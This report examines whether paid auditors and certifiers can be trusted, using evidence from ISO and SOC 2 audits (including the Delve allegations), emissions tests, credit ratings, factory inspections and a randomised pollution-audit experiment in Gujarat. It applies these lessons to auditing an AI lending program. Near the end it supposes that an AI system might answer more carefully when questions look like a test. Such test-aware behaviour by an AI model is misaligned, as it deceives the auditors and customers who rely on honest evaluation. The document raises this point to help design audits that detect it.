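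Boiral (2012) compared ISO certificates to academic degrees. Some companies, like some students, care more about the certificate than about learning. These companies cram before the audit, tidy up their records and return to their old habits after the auditor leaves. This kind of research can show how empty certification happens, but it can't measure how common it is.

King and colleagues compare ISO certificates with degrees, borrowing an argument from the economist Michael Spence. He showed that a degree can identify productive workers even if college teaches them nothing, as long as the degree is harder to get for less productive workers and the extra pay is worth the effort only for the productive ones. An ISO certificate could likewise identify well-run companies even if getting it doesn't improve them, provided that badly run companies find it much more expensive to get.

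### Does ISO/IEC 27001 prevent breaches?

There is very little evidence that companies with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates suffer fewer breaches. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* makes the claim in its title, but PECB is a certification business. PECB reports that only 22,349 companies had the certificate in 2013. If 5% of the companies large enough to suffer a giant breach were certified, there would be a 36% chance that a list of the 20 largest breaches included no certified company, even if the certificate made no difference.

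In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and non-certified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. Pandey identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the parts of the standard most relevant to preventing breaches. But a sample of breached organisations can't show how often certified companies avoid breaches.

Mirtsch et al. (2021) asked 125 certified companies in Germany why they had sought certification and what effects they had experienced. The survey had no comparison group, and companies that have paid for a certificate may be inclined to think it helped.

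Evidence on how investors value ISO 27001 certification is also mixed. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements and found that share prices rose more than expected. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) found a significant fall in share prices in an international sample. Neither result would settle the matter, because investors might welcome a certificate for the sales it brings or dislike it for its cost.

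A good study of whether certification reduces breaches would be hard to do. Certificates can look less effective than they are because companies with valuable data are more likely both to get certified and to be attacked, and because certified companies may detect breaches that others miss. But certified companies may also have had better security before they applied, which would bias the comparison the other way. There is some survey evidence from Israel that security controls reduce breaches, but a certificate could cover one office or data centre while an attacker gets in through another. For now, a bank should treat an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as evidence that Tessel has a process for managing security risks, and look elsewhere for evidence that the process works.

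### When customers insist

When customers require certificates, the certificates can stop distinguishing careful suppliers from careless ones. Suppose certification costs Tessel £40,000, because Tessel already keeps good records, and costs a careless rival £80,000. If a certificate brings in £60,000 of extra profit, only Tessel will buy one, and the bank can tell the two apart. If the bank then refuses to deal with uncertified suppliers, and its contract brings a profit of £200,000, both will buy one, and the bank can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

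But the careless rival has now spent £80,000. If much of that went on fixing real problems, the requirement did some good, even though it made the certificate useless for choosing a supplier. If the rival instead found a lenient certifier and spent £20,000 on paperwork, the requirement did almost no good. Strict auditing therefore matters most where certificates are compulsory in practice, which is also where firms have the strongest reason to look for an easy audit.

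Ford required its suppliers to get certified, and King and colleagues report that Ford, GM and Toyota all announced a preference for plants with ISO 14001 certificates. Potoski and Prakash put the initial cost of setting up an environmental management system and having it audited at $25,000 to over $100,000 per plant. That cost might deter a supplier that wants a certificate only for its image, but probably not one that would otherwise lose a large contract.

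Still, customers don't seem to use ISO 14001 purely as a formality. King and colleagues found that plants were more likely to get certified if their potential buyers were far away, with moderate evidence of the same for foreign buyers. Such buyers find it harder to see how a plant is run. Plants were also more likely to get certified if a potential buyer belonged to the same corporation. A plant has little need to advertise to its own corporation, so this suggests that some corporations use certificates to monitor their plants, though a company-wide policy could produce the same pattern.

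The certificates also conveyed some information. King and colleagues looked for signs of a working environmental system in the reports that plants filed with the US Environmental Protection Agency, such as process changes that came from internal audits or employees' suggestions. Certified plants were more likely to show these signs. This supports treating ISO 14001 as a weak signal of how a plant is managed, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the plant pollutes.

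### Where certification seems to work

Good results depend most clearly on how a company implements the standard, but a customer can't see this from the certificate. Outside scrutiny may help. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) uses data from 159 countries and argues that companies focus their certification efforts on visible air pollution rather than less visible water pollution. It also finds that the effect of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's regulations are, so a result from American plants may not hold elsewhere.

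In Potoski and Prakash's earlier study of American plants, frequent inspections and better-educated neighbours both made certification more likely. This shows that scrutiny encourages companies to apply, but not that it makes certification more effective. Regulators told them that they valued the certificate, but an official in Wisconsin said that very few would give certified plants "an auto pass". That is sensible, because a plant that expected fewer inspections in return for a certificate would have less reason to keep improving.

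Plants with mixed compliance records were the most likely to get certified, while plants that had always obeyed the rules and plants that had always broken them were the least likely. Potoski and Prakash estimated a smaller benefit from certification for plants with perfect records (6.5 percentage points) than for the full sample (7.7), and concluded that plants with past violations gain more. That is plausible, since those plants have more to fix, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

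The effect of certification may also depend on a firm's size. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment and found that certification might reduce toxic releases at large firms, but they didn't find the same for small ones. Large firms can afford staff to run the system between audits, whereas a small firm may pay a consultant to write documents that it then ignores.

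None of these studies changed who chose or paid the auditor, so they can't show how much of the empty certification comes from capture. Some of it would probably remain if the customer paid, because an auditor who visits for a few days a year can easily miss what happens the rest of the time. Customers can reduce the problem without changing who pays. If a bank asks Tessel for its latest audit report and proof that it fixed the faults, Tessel has a reason to maintain its system after the auditor leaves.

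## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

An American bank considering Tessel's program would probably ask for a SOC 2 report instead of an ISO certificate. System and Organization Controls (SOC) is a family of reports that dates from 2011. Accountants prepare them under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes how they grew from a niche corner of accounting into "a badge of trust".

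A SOC 2 report covers how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. A Type II report, the more demanding kind, lists the auditor's tests and their results, which an ISO certificate does not. The Journal of Accountancy podcast episode *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The auditor gives an opinion, and the customer must decide whether the findings are good enough. Many customers nevertheless treat the report as a certificate that a supplier either has or lacks.

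### What the auditor signs

Suppose Tessel claims that it cuts off departing employees' access to its systems within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether Tessel's controls are suitably designed on a particular date, so she would check whether its procedure should achieve this. For a Type II report, she also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year. She might pick ten people who left during that period and compare their leaving dates with the access logs. If two of them kept their access for a week, she records an exception in the report, where the bank can read about it.

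Tessel writes the description of its own system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor must choose the tests and reach the conclusions. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and Tessel can pay to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

Only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue a SOC 2 opinion, as Mondaq's *SOC 2 isn't a software feature* points out. A state board of accountancy, which is a government agency, grants the licence and can suspend it. Many firms also join the AICPA, which is voluntary, and have their work peer reviewed. SOC 2 Auditors, an anonymous guide for buyers, warns that people often confuse licensing, AICPA membership and peer review.

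In a peer review, outside accountants examine a firm's quality controls and a sample of its files. Firms enrolled in the AICPA's programme need one every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The reviewed firm normally hires the reviewer, so the overseer is again paid by the party it oversees. State boards can see firms' results, and customers can look up a firm's status in an AICPA database, as Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends.

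### The platform between client and auditor

Collecting evidence for a SOC 2 audit is tedious, and compliance-automation firms sell software to speed it up. The software can connect to a company's cloud accounts, gather records and supply template policies. Many of these platforms also refer clients to auditors, and some, such as Thoropass, combine the software with their own accounting firm. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, advertises audits up to 60% faster. Wolf & Company's *The Hidden Risks of Low-Cost SOC Audits* says that cheap providers often limit the client's choice of auditor, though Wolf & Company is an audit firm that competes with them.

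Referrals make the threat to leave much more powerful. In the earlier reputation model, with a 5% chance of discovery, an auditor can resist pressure from a start-up that supplies 1% of its profit, but not from a platform that refers 60% of its clients and could send them all elsewhere. The platform also sells those clients speed, so an auditor who delays reports by finding faults hurts its business.

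In February 2026, before the Delve allegations, the Journal of Accountancy warned that an auditor's independence could be in question if the auditor accepted unrealistic deadlines or if the referring platform promised clients a favourable outcome. *SOC engagements* (2026), which the journal published in April, told auditors to look closely at contracts that gave platforms control over auditors' judgement, income or access to evidence. The conflict of interest is real, although established accountants also have an interest in discouraging cheap rivals.

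### What the leaked drafts contained

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar assessments in days, and raised $32 million in 2025 at a valuation of about $300 million. That December, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its clients to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to the public. In March 2026, an employee of one client, using the pseudonym DeepDelver, published an analysis of the drafts, *Delve* (2026), accusing the company of fabricating evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Delve denies the accusations, and nobody has proved them in court.

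| Allegation | Evidence that DeepDelver gives | Reply or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delve produced nearly identical reports | One sentence about security software appears in 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts | The sentence is in the client's description of itself, where a template can be legitimate |
| The test results were copied too | All 259 Type II drafts contain the same results for several controls, down to a missing word | Auditors often reuse wording, though the facts should differ |
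| Conclusions came before the evidence | Drafts that clients hadn't yet filled in already contained the auditor's tests and verdict | Delve says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions |
| A small group of firms signed nearly everything | Over 99% of clients in the previous six months used either Accorp or Gradient | Delve says that clients can choose their auditors |

The most widely repeated figure, 493, is not the most damaging. It comes from a search for shared sentences, and start-ups that use the same platform might well describe their security in the same words.

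The 259 Type II drafts are harder to explain. In each, the auditor found that the control for security incidents couldn't be tested because the client had reported none. That could be true. If each company had a 1% chance of an incident in the period, there would be a 7% chance that none of the 259 had one. But every draft also recorded that the client had lost no customers. Even if each company had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion.

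DeepDelver compared several draft reports with the final versions on clients' websites and found no difference except the auditor's signature. If the same is true of the other reports, the defence that these were only drafts fails, because the auditors didn't replace the template's findings with real ones before signing.

The leak also doesn't represent all of Delve's clients, because the spreadsheet listed only Accorp audits. DeepDelver found that the report for Lovable, an AI coding company that used a different auditor, contained tests specific to Lovable. DeepDelver also emphasizes evidence that Accorp and Gradient operate mainly from India while using American addresses. An auditor's location is weak evidence of the quality of its audits, but it matters if Delve told clients that its auditors were based in the United States. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to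 Development Corporate, an advisory firm's blog.

### Delve's answer

Delve replied that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that the evidence it was accused of fabricating consisted of standard templates, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). On 3 April its founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and accused DeepDelver of using fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots, The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported. A day later the chief executive apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth. He promised a new network of auditors and free re-audits and security tests for every customer, according to Infinity Compliance (2026).

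Delve's template defence works for policies, which many companies copy. It works less well for board minutes. DeepDelver's company accepted Delve's ready-made minutes for a meeting that never took place, though Delve could say that it expected clients to replace them with their own. The defence is weakest for test results, because an auditor can reasonably reuse the wording of a test but not a finding about a particular client, such as whether it lost a customer.

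### What followed

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory about two weeks after DeepDelver's article. Delve's co-founder described this as parting ways. Hills reported in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Insight Partners, which led Delve's 2025 funding round, also distanced itself, according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Lovable and two other well-known clients said they were moving to rival platforms, Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reported. Delve said it would carry on.

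One lawsuit connects Delve to a data breach. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used software library, where it remained for about 40 minutes. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a major breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Within a week, Mercor faced five class actions. One, filed in a federal court in Texas, also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants (ComplianceHub, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that LiteLLM had displayed SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 credentials obtained through Delve, and that Delve had fabricated such credentials for its customers.

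Although Mercor itself was never a Delve client, Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) blames the breach on Mercor's trust in a fraudulent compliance start-up. Captain Compliance sells compliance services, so it benefits when a rival is discredited. The plaintiffs still have to show that honest audits would have made a difference, since a company with a genuine SOC 2 report can also have its passwords stolen.

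The AICPA responded in April with a paper by its ethics staff on auditors' business arrangements with platforms, and in May it alerted peer reviewers to the risk of copied reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains the alert without naming Delve or any audit firm. None of these accounts mentions a government investigation of Delve or disciplinary action by a state board, but state boards often keep complaints confidential, so this doesn't rule out a complaint.

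RISCPoint, which competes in the same industry, claimed in an August press release, *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), that the whole SOC 2 market was repeating the mistakes that destroyed Enron's auditor. The leaked drafts can't support that claim, since they come from one platform and mostly from one audit firm.

### Why customers didn't notice

Suppliers need a SOC 2 report mainly because customers ask for one. Scytale, another compliance platform, advertised at New York Tech Week with the message "your prospect just asked for SOC 2, and you don't have it" (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI*). A supplier in that position wants a report quickly. If the customer won't read it, a careful audit costs more than a careless one without winning more business.

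DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve fits this. The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a security test included, when DeepDelver's company threatened to use a competitor. Delve's process took about four hours, plus two for each employee, while doing the same work properly later took more than 200. Quite a few large customers never looked at the report, but stricter ones asked for evidence the company didn't have, and it lost several deals. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) argues that customers should ask whether a supplier does what its report describes, not whether it has one. The advice is sound, although Chio runs a company that sells vendor-risk checks.

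It can still be rational for a single customer not to read the reports. If a bank has 500 suppliers and each report takes four hours to read carefully, reading them all takes 2,000 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. When the bank finds a fault, the supplier's other customers also benefit without doing any of the work, so each customer can hope that another is reading.

Even a single Delve report might have made a reader suspicious. According to DeepDelver, the Type II reports that Accorp signed were presented as covering all five areas, from security to privacy, but contained tests only for security. The result they gave for cybersecurity insurance also had nothing to do with insurance. But SOC 2 reports are confidential, so no single customer could see that hundreds of other suppliers had the same report.

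### A check that would have found the copies

Before the alert, peer review was poorly suited to finding copied reports. The AICPA now tells reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough, since a copied report can look reasonable on its own. If timelines look too short or there are other warning signs, reviewers should often compare about five files from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work violates professional standards.

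Five files are enough to catch copying on the scale that DeepDelver alleges. If half of a firm's reports are copies, a random sample of five will include at least two of them 81% of the time. If only a fifth are copies, the chance falls to 26%. Comparing every report with software would work better and cost little. Firms could deposit their reports with the AICPA in confidence, so the comparison wouldn't require a public register.

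The timing is harder to fix. With a review every three years, an auditor that works at a platform's pace can sign hundreds of copied reports before anyone compares two of them. Text comparison is also easy to defeat now that a language model can reword 500 reports in an afternoon. Back-checking the facts would be more robust. DeepDelver's report recorded that an auditor had inspected evidence of daily backups, but the company didn't make daily backups. A reviewer who asked for that evidence would have found the problem, however the report was worded.

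### Fraud, capture or shopping

If an auditor signed findings without testing anything, or if Delve knowingly supplied evidence of events that never happened, that was fraud. Delve denies these allegations, and proving them would require evidence of what the people involved did and knew. The clients' part is less disputed. Haggling over price and choosing the fastest platform is ordinary shopping. It becomes certificate shopping when the client expects an easy audit, and DeepDelver says Delve's salespeople promised this by telling clients that none of them had ever failed an audit. Signing minutes of a meeting that didn't take place goes beyond shopping, even if the platform suggested it.

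Capture would mean that the auditors went easy on Delve's clients because they depended on Delve for business. Testing this would require comparing the firms' reports for Delve's clients with their reports for clients who came to them without Delve. DeepDelver offers one hint that the explanation may simply be low fees. A director of Gradient allegedly offered, with no platform involved, to arrange both a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for less than $2,000, though DeepDelver didn't publish the conversation. Even if the SOC 2 report were free, the fee would come to less than $170 a day over the usual 12 auditor-days for the ISO audit of a company like Tessel. An auditor can't afford to look closely at any client's evidence at that price, whether or not the client came through Delve.

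## Emissions tests, credit ratings and factory audits

The leaked Delve reports can't show whether the auditors would have been stricter with clients they needed less. Researchers need thousands of comparable assessments, made under different amounts of pressure on the assessor, to find that out. They have found them in car emissions tests, credit ratings, inspections of factories that supply big brands, and pollution audits in India.

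### Car tests with a rival two blocks away

New York State licenses private businesses, mainly repair shops, dealers and petrol stations, to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Testers therefore can't offer discounts, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars and then earn money from repairs. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of their service and repair income as gross profit.

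*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles of each station, or about two city blocks. Stations had an average of 1.6 such competitors. The study compared pass rates, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood.

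Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. The effect is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival led stations to pass a little over 1% of the cars they would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the predicted pass rate kept rising up to the sixth rival. Bennett and colleagues estimated that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

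Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. On average, 42% of drivers returned, so a station lost about five returning customers for every 100 cars it failed. If each would have brought $1,100 of gross profit from repairs, the average fail cost the station about $50 in the following year, which is more than the test fee. The station might also earn money by repairing the car it had failed, though the driver was free to take it elsewhere.

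Stations may also have passed more cars in busy areas because the cars there were in better condition. Three comparisons make this explanation less likely:

- **Stations without customers.** 442 stations tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of stations nearby. In fact they fell by about 0.8 points for each one, which suggests that busy areas differ from quiet ones in ways the researchers couldn't fully control for.
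- **Loyal customers.** Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, and extra rivals had no significant effect on whether their cars passed.
- **Cars that are harder to pass dishonestly.** A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults just before the test, but this also resets indicators that recover only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two of these indicators still unset, and newer cars with only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

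The last comparison suggests that a stricter test can protect against competitive pressure even if the client still chooses the tester. It isn't conclusive, because there were also fewer faults to hide in newer cars.

Each extra rival raised pass rates by 0.29 points at new stations, compared with 0.07 at established ones. Yet new stations with no rival nearby were about one point stricter than established ones. New stations have less future business to protect, so the reputation argument fits their stronger response to competition, but not their strictness where they had no rivals. The fixed price probably made the problem worse, because stations couldn't compete by cutting their fees. However, a very low fee can also lead a certifier to audit carelessly.

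Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that their results don't definitively show cause and effect, because businesses choose where to open. The leniency occurred despite active supervision. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of its stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company pays for the rating, and investors can read it for free. Agencies used to charge investors, but they switched in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to share ratings with others. A certifier that charged customers for AI certificates would have the same problem unless it could stop them from sharing the results.

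Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used such differences between industries to test whether the two established agencies' ratings got better or worse as Fitch grew.

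They got worse on all three measures:

- **Ratings rose.** When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher from S&P. After stricter controls, the estimate fell to about one in nine and was only weakly significant.
- **Ratings told investors less.** Investors normally demand higher interest from companies with worse ratings. Between industries with a fairly low Fitch share and those with a fairly high one, this link weakened by a third.
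- **Ratings predicted defaults less well.** In one analysis, where Fitch's share was fairly low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer. Where Fitch's share was fairly high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

The defaults are the most important evidence because they show whether the ratings were right. The ratings became worse at separating risky companies from safe ones. Investors could not correct for this by subtracting a step from every rating, as they could have if the agencies had only become more generous to everyone.

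Shopping for the best rating can't explain these results. S&P and Moody's rated almost every corporate bond publicly issued in the United States, whether or not the company paid, so a company couldn't hide a rating it disliked. Publishing nearly every rating, half of the remedy Bolton and colleagues proposed, evidently wasn't enough in this market. Competition also raised ratings more for heavily indebted companies, which gain most from a good rating. One would expect this pattern if the agencies were giving in to their clients.

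Becker and Milbourn thought the most likely explanation was that competition had reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, as in Strausz's model. Mistakes are also slow to appear, since agencies first rate many bonds 10 or even 20 years before the company has to repay them.

One weakness of the study is that Fitch didn't grow at random. It may have won business where the established agencies were already doing poor work. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and an industry's profits or demand for debt, and companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries weren't simply harder to judge. But unmeasured differences between industries could still matter, and they were a central concern when Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share in *Does Increased Competition Affect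 Credit Ratings?*

Competition doesn't always make credit ratings more generous. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, another agency, gained share. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

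Becker and Milbourn mention two markets where competition seems to have helped. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began to compete with the only established agency. Competition also improved the work of stock analysts. Investors indirectly pay these analysts, and it soon becomes clear whether the analysts' short-term predictions were right. This suggests that competition does most harm when the assessed company pays the assessor and mistakes take a long time to show. Both conditions probably hold for many AI certificates.

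### Who pays for a factory inspection

Brands that buy from factories abroad often require inspections for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. The inspectors, called social auditors, sometimes miss these problems. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits. Social auditors had certified weeks earlier that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions.

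Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Every factory was inspected at least twice, so the researchers could compare inspections of the same factory, and lasting differences between good and bad factories did not affect the comparison. The average inspection reported 6.5 violations.

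| Feature of the inspection | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor had inspected the same factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all female, compared with all male | About 5% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | About 2% more |
| The longest-serving auditor had more experience | More, but by less with each extra year |
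| An auditor had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The inspection was unannounced | No clear difference |

When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported about 0.6 fewer violations per inspection, a difference roughly as large as the effect of four training courses. On these figures, a brand could gain as much by insisting on well-trained auditors as by changing who pays. The finding on returning auditors supports rotating them, as Europe's medical-device rules generally require. Auditors who come back may overlook what they missed last time, or they may have become friendly with the managers.

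Nobody repeated these inspections, so Short and colleagues couldn't tell how many violations each factory had. Auditors who report more may be more thorough, or they may be listing trivial faults. Payers also weren't assigned at random, because brands usually decided who paid. Interviews suggested that a factory's record didn't influence the decision, but a brand that had heard worrying rumours might have been more willing to pay for an inspection itself. Brand-funded inspections would then have found more violations even if every auditor had been equally strict.

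The effect could also be larger in an ordinary certification market. Brands nearly always decided which factories the company inspected, so even a factory that paid had less control over the company than Tessel would have over its certifier.

Compliance Week's *The auditor's role in supply chain due diligence* discusses a New York Times investigation into auditors who missed child labour. Some of the auditors said that the firms that hired them, or the companies that arranged and paid for the audits, had pressed them for lenient findings. But some audits failed for simpler reasons, such as auditors leaving before the children arrived for the night shift or not speaking the workers' language. A different payer wouldn't have helped with those problems without also paying for longer visits or better-qualified auditors.

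### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where researchers changed the rules for some auditors and then checked whether their reports were true. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and reports to the state pollution regulator.

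The system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. It could also close a polluting plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it used these powers. About 10% of the plants later studied had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the experiment.

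The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose at random which plants would enter a reformed system. It covered 233 of them, and the other 240 continued under the old rules. Because the choice was random, any large difference that emerged between the groups was probably due to the reform, which made four changes:

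1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Fixed fees from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they found. The money came from a fund that the researchers had raised, not from the plant.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The colleges weren't allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.
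4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent the engineers to plants in the old system, whose auditors didn't know that anyone might check their work. For particulates, a form of air pollution that harms the lungs, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Invented readings would explain this pattern well, since a figure just under the limit is legal and more believable than a very low one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors'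 readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

False passes were about 80% less common under the reformed system, falling to roughly 5% of readings. Some false reporting continued. Auditors put 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The old system's false passes resulted largely from the terms on which auditors worked. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore wasn't due to the reform attracting more honest auditors. Incompetence can't explain the difference either, because a firm that could take an accurate reading at one plant could have done so at another.

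The researchers also measured pollution in both groups about six months after the last audits and found that it had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

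This is much better evidence of improvement than the studies of ISO certificates, because the stricter audits were assigned to plants at random. But the plants changed because a regulator who could punish them read the reports. If Tessel's bank files a certificate without reading it, a more honest audit gives Tessel little reason to improve its program.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the Gujarat experiment's reformed group got the whole package of changes, so the result doesn't prove that clients shouldn't pay their auditors. The payer changed, but the fee also rose to nearly double the old average. Auditors may have reported honestly because they could finally afford to take the measurements, or because they feared the engineers' checks.

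Duflo and colleagues thought that the changes depended on one another:

- **Higher fees without back-checks** might have achieved little, because an auditor could have pocketed the extra money and invented the readings as before, or taken a bribe from the plant.
- **Back-checks without random assignment** would have left auditors with a reason to be lenient, since plants could still have chosen the most accommodating one.
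- **Random assignment at the old price** would have left auditors unable to pay for proper measurements.

The reputation argument supports the same conclusion. Random assignment removed the auditor's main reward for lying, which was future business from the plant. Back-checks raised the chance of being caught. If an auditor invented readings at ten plants and engineers had a 20% chance of checking each one, they had an 89% chance of checking at least one. Higher fees meant that an auditor who was caught had more income to lose.

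Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, and Duflo and colleagues present evidence that it improved reporting further. But they didn't randomise its introduction, so auditors might have improved for other reasons, such as growing used to the back-checks.

The Gujarat study did not test every combination of the four changes, which would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, probably too few to detect the smaller effects. Governments that want the same results should therefore be cautious about copying only the cheapest part. In the factory inspections, reported violations differed by only 8% depending on who paid, while the Gujarat package cut false passes by about 80%. The comparison is loose because the two figures measure different things, but it fits the view that changing the payer does much less when nobody checks the auditor's work.

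### Repeating the measurement for AI

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because pollution is easy to measure again. Engineers could use the same equipment at the same chimney within days and compare the result with a legal limit. A large enough gap between their reading and the auditor's was evidence against the auditor, even though pollution varies from day to day. Many claims about AI systems are harder to check this way.

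| Claim about Tessel's loan program | Could a second assessor check it? |
|---|---|
| It quotes the wrong interest rate in fewer than 2% of answers | Yes, by putting new questions to the same version and comparing the answers with the bank's rates |
| Tessel investigates every complaint within a week | Mostly, by drawing another sample of complaints, if the records are genuine |
| It treats similar borrowers alike | Partly, but two honest assessors could disagree about which borrowers are similar |
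| It is unlikely to cause serious harm in future | Hardly, because no single measurement settles it and no fixed limit exists |

The first claim may be even easier to check than pollution, because an assessor can keep an exact copy of the program and test it again later but can't re-measure past emissions. Adding questions to the test also takes little effort. A program with a true error rate of 3% would have a 28% chance of meeting the 2% limit in a test of 200 questions, but less than a 1% chance in a test of 2,000. The back-check must use the saved copy, however. If Tessel updates its program every week, a result for the current version may contradict an auditor's correct result for the old one.

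A company is harder to audit when it can behave differently during a test. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. An AI system could similarly give more careful answers to questions that look like a test. Assessors would need unannounced tests or a sample of real conversations to detect this.

For the last two claims, a disagreement between assessors doesn't show that either was lenient. Paying auditors for accuracy is then risky, because if they lose money whenever they differ from the second assessor, they have a reason to guess what that assessor will say instead of reporting what they found. They might, for example, all use the same simple fairness test because it gives repeatable results, even if it misses the borrowers who are treated worst.

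The main Gujarat results therefore depend on cheap re-measurement. Without it, the researchers couldn't have counted the false passes, punished inaccurate auditors or shown that the plants had become cleaner. Random assignment and fixed fees don't require re-measurement, and a government could introduce both for AI auditors now. But an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being checked can get away with very little work, so those two changes alone are unlikely to cut false passes by 80%.

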